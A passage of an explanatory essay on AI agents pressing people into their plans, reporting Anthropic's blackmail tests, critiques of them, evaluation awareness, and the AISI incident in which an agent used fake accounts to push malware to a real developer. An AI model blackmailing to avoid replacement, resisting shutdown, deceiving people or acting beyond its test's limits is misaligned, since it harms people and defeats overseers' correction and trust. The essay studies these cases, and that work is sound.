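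Arrests have done little to deter the people doing the hiring. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found that Russian attacks in Europe roughly quadrupled between 2022 and 2023 and nearly tripled the year after, though his count includes attacks that didn't use online recruits. A recruiter who stays in Russia loses very little when the police catch someone he has never met. An AI agent on a company's servers is easier to stop than such a recruiter, because the company can switch it off, but someone first has to work out that the agent did the hiring.

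### What goes wrong for the employer

The workers are the most obvious weakness. If a plan needs ten independent errands and each worker does the job properly nine times out of ten, all ten succeed only about 35 per cent of the time. If each worker is reliable seven times out of ten, the figure falls to 3 per cent. People who don't know the purpose of a job are also less able to notice and fix problems. Even a prompt worker adds delay. The TaskRabbit worker answered the second puzzle within about five minutes, but the CAPTCHA still expired, and ARC Evals thought this was plausibly because going through a person was slow. The model had also stopped to review and tip him before it submitted his answer.

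An employer that can't see the work has to ask for proof. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37 per cent of the real requests called for a photograph and 31 per cent called for something that identified the worker. Among those labelled as coming from agents, 57 per cent called for a photograph. Such proof makes it harder for a worker to cheat, and it also records what she did and for whom.

The AI may be no more reliable than the people it hires. The AI Village agents believed in a mailing list that didn't exist, and Luna forgot its own rules. But this limit is the least likely to last, because the models improve every few months.

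Platforms can screen the tasks people post. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 of their 303 tasks, 51 of which they had judged to be security risks. They devised the rules after studying the same tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. Such rules are also designed to catch requests that sound suspicious, such as creating accounts in bulk, so they would do little about an errand that sounds ordinary because the request doesn't reveal its purpose.

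Dividing a plan can hide it from the workers, but the platform can still see all the tasks that one account has posted, and the bank can see all the payments. Mehta and Deshkumar linked tasks to the same poster from public data alone, using account numbers, timing and repeated wording. Unwitting workers also make better witnesses than blackmailed ones, since they have no secret to protect and good reason to explain how they became involved. Huong could tell the police about the men who had hired her, although by then Kim was dead and the main suspects had left.

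Someone has to notice that separate events might be connected. If the database agent paid a courier with a company card, the courier would see a parcel and the card issuer would see a small, ordinary payment. Whoever checks the company's expenses would be best placed to question the payment, because they would know that maintaining a database doesn't normally require a courier.

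## What do models do in tests that offer them a chance to blackmail?

Unlike a courier's errand, a blackmail message can't pass for ordinary business, and so far we have only supposed that the database agent would send one. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether models send such messages by placing them in an invented company, giving them a secret and a reason to use it, and counting the threats. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has done most of this work. Models made many threats in its early tests and none in its latest, but it is hard to tell how much of the change reflects better behavior.

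### The first result

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also published a *system card*, a report on its tests of the model. In one group of tests, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The model's standing instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

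Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. A model's output is partly random, so researchers run a scenario many times and report how often a behaviour occurs. Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and said it shared Opus 4's values. The rate was higher still when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

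The 84 per cent figure applies only to a scenario that Anthropic designed so that the model could either blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When Opus 4 had other ways to stay in operation, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision.

Anthropic found no sign that Opus 4 had hidden goals, and did not consider its behaviour a major new risk. The extreme behaviour was hard to produce, and the model reasoned about it openly. In other tests, when researchers told the model to subtly do something harmful while carrying out a harmless request, it consistently made the harm obvious. These results fit Dassanayake and colleagues' prediction that explicit threats would be the easiest kind of manipulation for a monitor to catch.

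### Sixteen models

In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers. The title is Anthropic's term for agents that take harmful actions nobody asked for, either to pursue a goal or to avoid being replaced. In a post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic stressed the problem was not unique to its own models.

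In the main scenario, the model is an email assistant called Alex. It learns from the company's emails that Kyle, an executive, will wipe it at five o'clock that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. Its instructions give it a goal, such as serving American interests, that the company's new leadership does not share. Nobody tells it to blackmail anyone. OKDiario's *Esta IA intentó chantajear a un directivo*, a Spanish news article, describes a message in which Claude threatened to tell the executive's wife and superiors about the affair, but promised to keep it confidential if he cancelled the wipe.

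Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 79 per cent. Some models blackmailed him much less often. OpenAI's o3 had trouble understanding the original scenario, and in an adapted version it blackmailed him in 9 per cent of runs.

The researchers also varied the two pressures on the model: the conflict over its goal and the threat of replacement. Without either pressure, none of the models blackmailed anyone. Either one alone led at least some models to do something harmful, and some blackmailed someone even when the replacement system would have pursued the same goal.

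Telling the models not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail considerably but didn't end it. Palisade Research found a similar result in an experiment on shutdown. According to OKDiario, o3 interfered with a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. A company should give its agents such instructions, since they take almost no effort to add, but it can't treat them as a guarantee.

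In another experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real or a test. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it concluded that it was a test. This difference became more important as models got better at recognising tests.

### A threat that nobody received

Kyle is fictional, so the experiments measure how often a model attempts coercion but not how often a real person would give in.

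A real Kyle might well refuse. He controls the wipe and could carry it out at once, before the agent has sent anything, whereas cancelling it would leave the agent free to use his secret against him again. But he may not realize this with his marriage at stake and a few minutes to decide. The agent would also be in a much stronger position if it had arranged for the emails to go to somebody else automatically.

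Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identified patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to concepts such as desperation, calm and anger, then strengthened or weakened them, a technique called *steering*. The blackmail tests used an early, unreleased version of the model, which blackmailed in 22 per cent of runs across a set of similar scenarios without steering. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Moderate "anger" also led to more blackmail, but at high levels the model told the entire company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret as leverage.

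These findings show that the blackmail had causes inside the model that researchers could find and change, and that a model that writes threats may not be good at using them. Anthropic stresses that they don't mean the model felt desperate or angry.

### How much does a contrived scenario tell us?

The most thorough critics of these experiments work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), compares research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later found, by recording and counting every interaction, that trainers had been unconsciously prompting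 the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues suspect that some AI experiments prompt the behaviour in much the same way. They distinguish a model's *capability* (what it can do) from its *propensity* (what it tends to do). The blackmail scenario ruled out other ways to meet the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They think it shows that models can behave harmfully, but reveals relatively little about how often they would in less contrived situations.

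This criticism is right about frequency. The number of real threats depends on both how often an agent ends up in such a position and what it does there. If a situation like Kyle's came up once in every ten million tasks, a model that blackmailed 84 per cent of the time would make about eight threats in 100 million tasks. If it came up once in ten thousand, the model would make about 8,400. Nobody knows how often such situations come up, and repeating the experiment can't show how often they do.

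The researchers disclosed that they had closed off the alternatives to blackmail, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They claimed that ordinary safety training had not ruled out blackmail, and one well-documented scenario is enough to establish that. Summerfield and colleagues also complain that many studies of scheming lack control conditions, but this applies less to the June study, which included a version with neither pressure.

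The prompts also placed the affair and the shutdown close together, with little else to read. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that this might have made blackmail unusually obvious and might have inclined the model to use every detail it was given. In a real mailbox, an agent would have to connect two messages among thousands of routine ones, although companies want agents to be good at making such connections.

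Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless cover story. For example, a model might have instructions to recommend one dessert and then learn that another is better. Nobody would see a threat to humanity if the model wavered between the two, but Summerfield and colleagues argue that this test has the same structure as many experiments on scheming. The comparison is a good way to find out whether conflicting instructions simply confuse a model. It seems less damaging to the blackmail results, because safety training is supposed to make a model treat blackmail differently from a choice of dessert.

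### Was the model only telling a story?

Language models learn from enormous amounts of fiction, in which an AI that discovers a secret just before its shutdown is a familiar character. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an accomplished actor. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly hasn't shown that he is willing to hurt people, and we can't predict from his performance how he will behave offstage.

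The Next Web objected in May 2026 that calling the behaviour role-play doesn't help much, since the harm is the same. This seems right where agents have real tools, because an agent that plays a blackmailer through a working email account sends a real email. But the explanation still matters for predicting and preventing blackmail. If models blackmail because they treat a situation as a story, they should do it less often in work that doesn't resemble one, and developers might reduce it by changing the stories models are trained on.

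Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of cases when it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was a test, but this difference doesn't settle whether it was playing along with a story. A model doing that might be expected to blackmail more when it recognised the fiction, and Opus 4 blackmailed much less. However, a model that recognises a safety test may behave in whatever way passes it. Opus 4 may also have been writing in character as Alex when it said the situation was real, since Alex would believe his company existed.

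Anthropic later accepted a version of the story explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it had learned to expect an AI in that position to act. Models first learn to predict text, mostly written by people, in a stage called *pretraining*. Later training teaches them to behave as a helpful assistant. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all the safety training in that later stage used ordinary chat without tools. Anthropic now thinks this did not fully prepare Claude to work as an agent, so when it had an email account and faced a dilemma, it behaved as pretraining suggested. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company as mainly blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

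Kutasov and colleagues found that, in a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training had become attached to the Claude character. It still behaved badly quite often under its own name. They also trained a model on invented stories in which AIs behave well, and it did fewer harmful things in the tests even though none of the stories was about blackmail.

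These results make the explanation plausible, but they don't prove that science fiction caused the behavior. The researchers added good stories but didn't test the effect of removing the bad ones. Pretraining data also includes many accounts of human blackmailers, and a model could learn the method from those alone.

### Training models not to do it

To reduce this misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios like the ones in the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the assistant did not misbehave. Its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent across three tests, which offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

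They had more success when the responses also included reasoning about ethics. To produce these responses, they gave the model extra instructions, such as to act openly and leave final decisions to humans, then removed the instructions before training on the responses. The average misconduct rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with a larger set of examples. These figures average three kinds of misconduct in experimental versions of one model, so they aren't blackmail rates for any Claude model that people use.

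Training so closely on the test may teach a model to behave well only in scenarios that look like it. Kutasov and colleagues therefore tried training on conversations in which a user asks for advice about a dilemma. The user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant explains why that would or wouldn't be acceptable. The model has no tools in these conversations and isn't in danger of being replaced. Training on this "difficult advice" worked as well as training on the larger set of look-alike scenarios, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it improved the model's behaviour more on a broader assessment.

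The quality of the advice mattered. In the last step of preparing the advice, a model rewrote each response to fit Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. Models trained on the advice also reasoned differently in the blackmail test. In one example, the model considered blackmailing Kyle, telling his superiors about his private life, and raising legitimate concerns about the timing. It decided to accept the shutdown because the company's leaders had the right to change their priorities.

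In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with positive stories reduced blackmail itself from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped, although the model never needed the tools. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on the original evaluation, meaning it never blackmailed anyone in that test.

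This is good evidence that training can largely remove the behaviour in these scenarios. But Anthropic developed the training, ran the tests and reported the scores. We also can't infer anything from Claude's perfect score about the current models of the other companies whose systems blackmailed Kyle in 2025, since those companies may have used different training or done nothing about the problem.

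### Better conduct or better recognition?

A model may also score well because it has detected signs of a test. This is called *evaluation awareness*, and the term also covers cases where a model mistakes a real situation for a test. The model only has to respond differently to signs that a situation is artificial, such as a company whose emails are all about either a shutdown or an affair.

The figures for Opus 4 show how large the effect could be. Suppose a model blackmails in 55.1 per cent of the runs it takes to be real and 6.5 per cent of those it takes to be tests. If it identifies a fifth of the runs as tests, its overall rate is about 45 per cent. If it identifies nine-tenths of them, its rate falls to about 11 per cent, even though it behaves as before when it thinks the situation is real. Better recognition alone wouldn't bring the rate to zero, so a perfect score suggests that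 something else has changed too. The model may now never blackmail anyone, or it may never do so when it suspects a test.

Anthropic has been somewhat inconsistent about how much the perfect scores show. It withheld the full results of the blackmail, murder and framing tests from the Haiku 4.5 system card, which Willison quotes, because the model often remarked that it was being tested. The card says Anthropic did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real extreme situations. Seven months later, Anthropic began its list of perfect scores with the same model.

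| Model | Blackmail in Anthropic's tests | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 84%, and up to 96% | The scenarios left few alternatives |
| Early version of Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | Anthropic never released it |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Near zero | It had trained on similar scenarios and often recognised tests |
| Haiku 4.5 | Zero | It had trained on similar scenarios and often recognised tests |
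| Opus 4.5 | Zero | It may have recognised tests without mentioning it |

The figures in the table come from somewhat different scenarios, so they show the decline only roughly. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations, as one would expect if its good score came partly from training on similar scenarios.

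Researchers have also tried to make a model less aware that it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Sonnet 4.5 developed stronger internal patterns during training for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content", and that emails from a blackmail test activated them. When Anthropic suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned being tested much less and in some cases misbehaved more. This is the most direct evidence that recognising the test was preventing some of the bad behaviour, although suppressing the patterns can also affect other things in the model. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the same model for deception, could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the model's good results, Fortune (2025) reported.

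*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the number of runs in which a model mentions being tested as a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, since it may do so without writing it down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to look for this unwritten recognition. One copy of the model turns the model's internal activity into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A closer reconstruction presumably means that the description captured more of the activity.

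In blackmail tests where Claude neither blackmailed anyone nor mentioned a test, some of the descriptions still referred to a scenario constructed to manipulate it. The method also found signs that Claude thought it was being tested in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, though Claude never said so in those runs. It found such signs on 26 per cent of the problems in a widely used coding benchmark, but in fewer than 1 per cent of real conversations. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes invent details, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the gap between tests and real use.

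That gap is troubling because a model that can tell tests from real use could behave well only when it is being tested, though this doesn't show that any model does. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

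There are also good reasons to think some of the improvement is real. The models in the training experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so their pretraining data couldn't have included it. Later models' data may well have, since the case was widely reported. The training conversations about users' dilemmas also don't look like the test, so they probably didn't work mainly by teaching models to spot it. Most likely, training made the models less inclined to blackmail while they also got better at recognising tests, but a score of zero doesn't show how much each change contributed.

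More runs of the same scenarios wouldn't help us tell them apart either. If a model never blackmails in 1,000 independent runs, we can be fairly confident that its true rate in those scenarios is below about 0.3 per cent. But Anthropic's suite consisted of many variants of three basic stories, and a model that recognises a story once will probably recognise its variants. Kutasov and colleagues accept that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios nobody has tried.

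Researchers could make the tests harder to recognise by building them from records of ordinary work and hiding the secret among thousands of dull emails. They would still have to include a secret and a reason to use it, and those details gave the earlier scenarios away. They could instead study agents in real use, where models rarely seem to suspect a test, but an agent may work for months without coming across anything it could use as blackmail.

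## What has happened outside the laboratory?

In July 2026, during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent spent 34 hours trying to get a real software developer to accept malicious code. This is the best-documented case so far of an AI system pressing a real person to carry out a step of its plan. The other known cases are less certain or involve no identifiable plan.

### The AISI incident

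AISI measures how well AI models can break into computer networks. It builds a simulated company network, called a *cyber range*, hides a piece of data in it and tells an agent to retrieve it. Between 25 and 28 July it ran one of these challenges 122 times, using two ranges and seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, disclosed that in 10 of those runs agents had gone beyond the limits of the test and taken 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which the company offers only to selected cybersecurity partners, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

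Those totals make the behaviour look more widespread than it was, because most of the 19 actions came from a single agent pursuing a single idea. The number of runs in which a model overstepped is more informative. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These rates still aren't a fair comparison of the two models, because AISI hasn't established that it tested them under matching conditions, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

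In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried the permitted methods and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the range regularly contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. It guessed that the machine installed software from there and looked for the project that supplied it. One project's name matched a word from the exercise's theme, and a developer's email domain matched a record in the simulated network. Both matches were coincidences, but the agent settled on myNetwork, a real program for scanning networks, and planned to hide malicious code in it to take control of the machine.

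The agent couldn't change myNetwork by itself. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but only a *maintainer*, someone responsible for the code, can accept it. The agent therefore needed the maintainer's approval, just as the database agent needed the administrator's.

### How the agent pressed its case

The agent submitted its code under the name miraholt31, along with a genuine bug fix that gave the maintainer a reason to accept it. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, came across the submission by chance. Reuters (2026) reports that more than 20 companies had turned him down for internships and that he was looking for projects to help with so he would have work to show employers. He saw that the proposed change contained malware and posted a public warning.

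The agent replied from the account miraholt31 that the code was harmless. It then joined the discussion from a second account, posing as Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany who used the program, had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. The agent used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification. According to Socket's *UK Cyber Test*, the agent timed the two accounts' comments so that they would seem unrelated. When it could no longer deny that the code was malicious, it called the code an honest mistake and claimed to have fixed it, but replaced it with a new version of the malware.

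The agent also privately sent the developers five file transfers from invented senders. It used two to deliver malware and three to try to persuade the maintainer to accept the change. AISI couldn't establish whether anyone opened them. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* adds that the agent signed one bug report in Danish to seem more convincing to a Danish-speaking maintainer.

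Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." To him, it looked as if he, a student with no connection to the project, was contradicting two people who knew the code. But he could check his claim without deciding whom to trust. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude to look at it, and both checks confirmed that he was right. The maintainer then closed the proposal "for security reasons", and the agent's run ended without success.

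Demir assumed throughout that he was arguing with a human hacker, because the other side was lying to him. He learned it was an AI agent when AISI contacted him. Accounts of the exchange differ slightly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the agent told the maintainer his warning was unfair, but Reuters, drawing on archived messages, attributes the warning to Demir.

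The agent relied on deception, mainly about who was speaking, and on the ordinary discomfort of holding out against people who seem to agree with one another. None of this was coercion in the sense defined earlier, because the agent never told the maintainer that anything bad would happen to him if he refused. The second account matters most here because it shows that one agent can pose as a group of people, and the target may take their agreement as evidence. In nearly all the persuasion experiments described earlier, a single AI talked to a single person, who knew how many others were in the conversation.

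AISI had never before seen unprompted deception this severe aimed at a real person. It found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the outcome had been close and had depended on human vigilance. Demir wasn't a reviewer for myNetwork, and nobody had asked him to look.

### What the test conditions contributed

AISI acknowledges that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, which meant they could reach GitHub without breaking out of anything. It had also switched off the *cyber classifiers*, filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do without them. Both choices were common in such tests.

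Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. AISI noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within about an hour, but by then the agent had been targeting the developers for more than a day. The instructions also didn't forbid the agents to deceive people or use the internet against them. AISI explains that such a ban hadn't seemed necessary for models with safety training.

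Some runs also had a faulty prompt. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that AISI had given agents on the harder range the instructions for the easier one, which prohibited access to the part of the network they needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route anyway in 7 of 10 runs with the faulty prompt. An agent that believes its task has no permitted solution is under much the same pressure as one that learns it will be wiped at five o'clock. But the faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

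These conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this for a paying customer, who would have the filters switched on and would seldom set it a task with no permitted solution. They matter less to whether a model would deceive a stranger without being asked, since many agents in ordinary use have internet access and an email account. It is also unclear whether filters built to recognise cyberattacks would have stopped a friendly comment from Lena Brandt.

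### Replaying the transcript

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the incident. They worked separately but discussed their findings with each other. AISI has shared the transcripts with METR for an outside review.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives AISI's account. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks the agent periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from that. The researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious change, edited the summary, and let the model carry on for up to 50 steps. A simulator with no internet connection generated the responses to its actions, so nobody outside could come to harm.

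The researchers first removed misleading words, such as "persona" for a real developer. They then added up to 16 clarifications, each stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, or that the internet was real. In separate copies of the same situation, they asked the model directly whether attacking would harm anyone.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was outside the task and would harm a real person, but it kept attacking when it resumed the task. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack or prepared one in all 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be as low as about 86 per cent. Telling the model who would get hurt therefore had no visible effect at this stage. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

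The researchers also studied how Mythos 5 justified treating the maintainer as part of the simulation, and catalogued 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In the most common one, the model noticed a file in the project meant for AI coding assistants and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI planted by the test's designers, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued, circularly, that the maintainer couldn't be an innocent stranger because the designers would never have an agent attack one. Sometimes it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake.

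Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that allowed the model to keep going. If the model had simply been confused, we would expect some of its bad arguments to support the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

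We can learn only so much from the model's written reasoning. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs where models attacked included any reasoning about possible harm. The model's stated belief that people were simulated may also be an excuse it produces after settling on an action, so we can't conclude that Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had believed otherwise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent reasoning in the original transcript that it was more likely "that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real", but the agent still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

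### Where the investigations differ

Anthropic also replayed the transcript, and its results at first seem to contradict AISI's. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. When Anthropic edited the agent's notes to warn that its actions could harm real people, that rate fell to 13 per cent, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Similar information made no difference in AISI's replays.

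The most likely explanation is timing. Anthropic gave that warning before the attack began, whereas AISI started its replays when the agent had already chosen its target and was about to submit the code. Anthropic, too, found that the model rarely stopped once the attack was under way. It stopped on its own in 2 per cent of replays, and in only 5 per cent when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

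Anthropic describes this as "momentum". The agent's notes on its progress treated the plan as sound, and each later step relied on those notes. AISI puts more weight on biased reasoning. The two explanations are compatible, and both fit AISI's finding that the longer Mythos 5 worked on the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although it had learned nothing to support this. If momentum is the main cause, a well-timed warning or a fresh set of notes might prevent most attacks. If biased reasoning is the main cause, fresh notes might not help, because the model could again reason its way to whatever suits the task.

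Anthropic called the use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). Anthropic had not seen this behaviour in its own evaluations, and it concluded that the model had no goals of its own and focused on its assigned task throughout. AISI likewise thinks any "motivation" was probably to complete the task.

### Why did newer models do better?

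To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a cybersecurity challenge with a specified target and a record of failed attempts. The researchers counted how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone uninvolved, and looked at why they held back when they didn't try.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
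|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The results show that Mythos 5 was unusual but not unique, and that a low score can have more than one cause. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but mostly because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might behave worse. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs the model correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

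Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but the two organisations disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved better because they recognised a safety test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2 per cent of its runs, and the later Anthropic models did so far more often. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays of the original incident, but it also showed more awareness there that it might be in a test.

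Claude's perfect scores in the blackmail tests raise the same difficulty, and these experiments don't resolve it. Anthropic knows what it changed in training but has a stake in the answer, while AISI has less of a stake but can't see the training. It would help to know how the newer models behave in runs where they show no sign of suspecting a test, though a model may suspect one without writing it down.

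### Other incidents in 2026

In the same months, several companies disclosed incidents in which agents under test reached real systems. Thubron describes how OpenAI's models escaped a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Järviniemi and colleagues list other incidents involving Meta and Google. The agents in the Hugging Face and Google incidents are known to have broken into computers, but are not known to have manipulated or coerced people.

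That fits the earlier argument that an agent with a technical route has little reason to involve anyone. Mythos 5 turned to the maintainer only after its permitted attempts had failed, and because it needed his approval. Anthropic separately reviewed other incidents from its own cybersecurity tests. It used Claude to search 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found only the four incidents it already knew about at that level of severity. This suggests that such events are rare, but the search could have missed some, because an agent that writes that its targets are simulated may convince a monitor as well. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident for that reason.

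### The agent that attacked a maintainer's reputation

In February 2026, five months before the AISI incident, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the change because the project requires a human to be responsible for contributions. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. It had looked up his past work, and it accused him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his own position.

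The post and the rejected code were public, so there is little doubt about what appeared, but it is much less clear who decided on the post. Someone later anonymously claimed to be the agent's operator and described the project as an experiment in letting an agent contribute to scientific software. By this account, the operator gave the agent little supervision, didn't tell it to attack Shambaugh and didn't read the post before it went up. But the operator had also given the agent a personality description that encouraged strong opinions and included an instruction not to back down. Since the operator stayed anonymous, outsiders can't check how much else that person did.

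If the account is true, no person chose this attack, but someone made it more likely by telling the agent never to back down and then no longer watching it. That person would bear much of the responsibility.

It also wasn't quite coercion, because the agent didn't threaten Shambaugh before he decided, so he had no chance to comply. It punished him afterwards, and its code remained rejected. But public punishment by one agent could give leverage to unrelated agents. A maintainer who has read about Shambaugh may hesitate before rejecting the next agent's code, even if that agent never mentions writing a blog post.

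### An unverified report of blackmail

Only one widely repeated story describes an AI agent blackmailing a real person. The technology site TechCrunch reported it in January 2026, citing Barmak Meftah, a partner at the cybersecurity investment firm Ballistic Ventures. In his account, an employee tried to stop an agent from doing what it was trying to do. The agent searched the employee's inbox, found inappropriate emails, and threatened to forward them to the board of directors.

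This would be attempted coercion by any of the definitions discussed earlier. But the story came second-hand, without the name of the company, the employee or the model, and with no record of the messages. Meftah's firm had invested in a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, which gave him a reason to tell the story. It also closely resembles Anthropic's test with Kyle, which the press had covered widely six months before. He may have been describing a real event, since the tests show that models could write such a message, or he may have heard a version of the test that was no longer described as a test. The story shouldn't count as a case until somebody produces the messages or a witness.

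### Chatbot users who acted on what they read

In other cases a person did act, sometimes with terrible results, but the AI was probably not trying to achieve anything. In August 2025 Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose mental abilities had declined after a stroke. A Meta chatbot with the persona of a young woman assured him that she was real, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to the train and died three days later.

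In a lawsuit filed against Google in March 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot led his son to believe it was his wife. He says it sent his son, armed with knives, to intercept a lorry that never came near Miami airport, and later encouraged him to end his life. Google responded that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. The complaint gives one side's account, and quotations in a complaint are chosen to support it.

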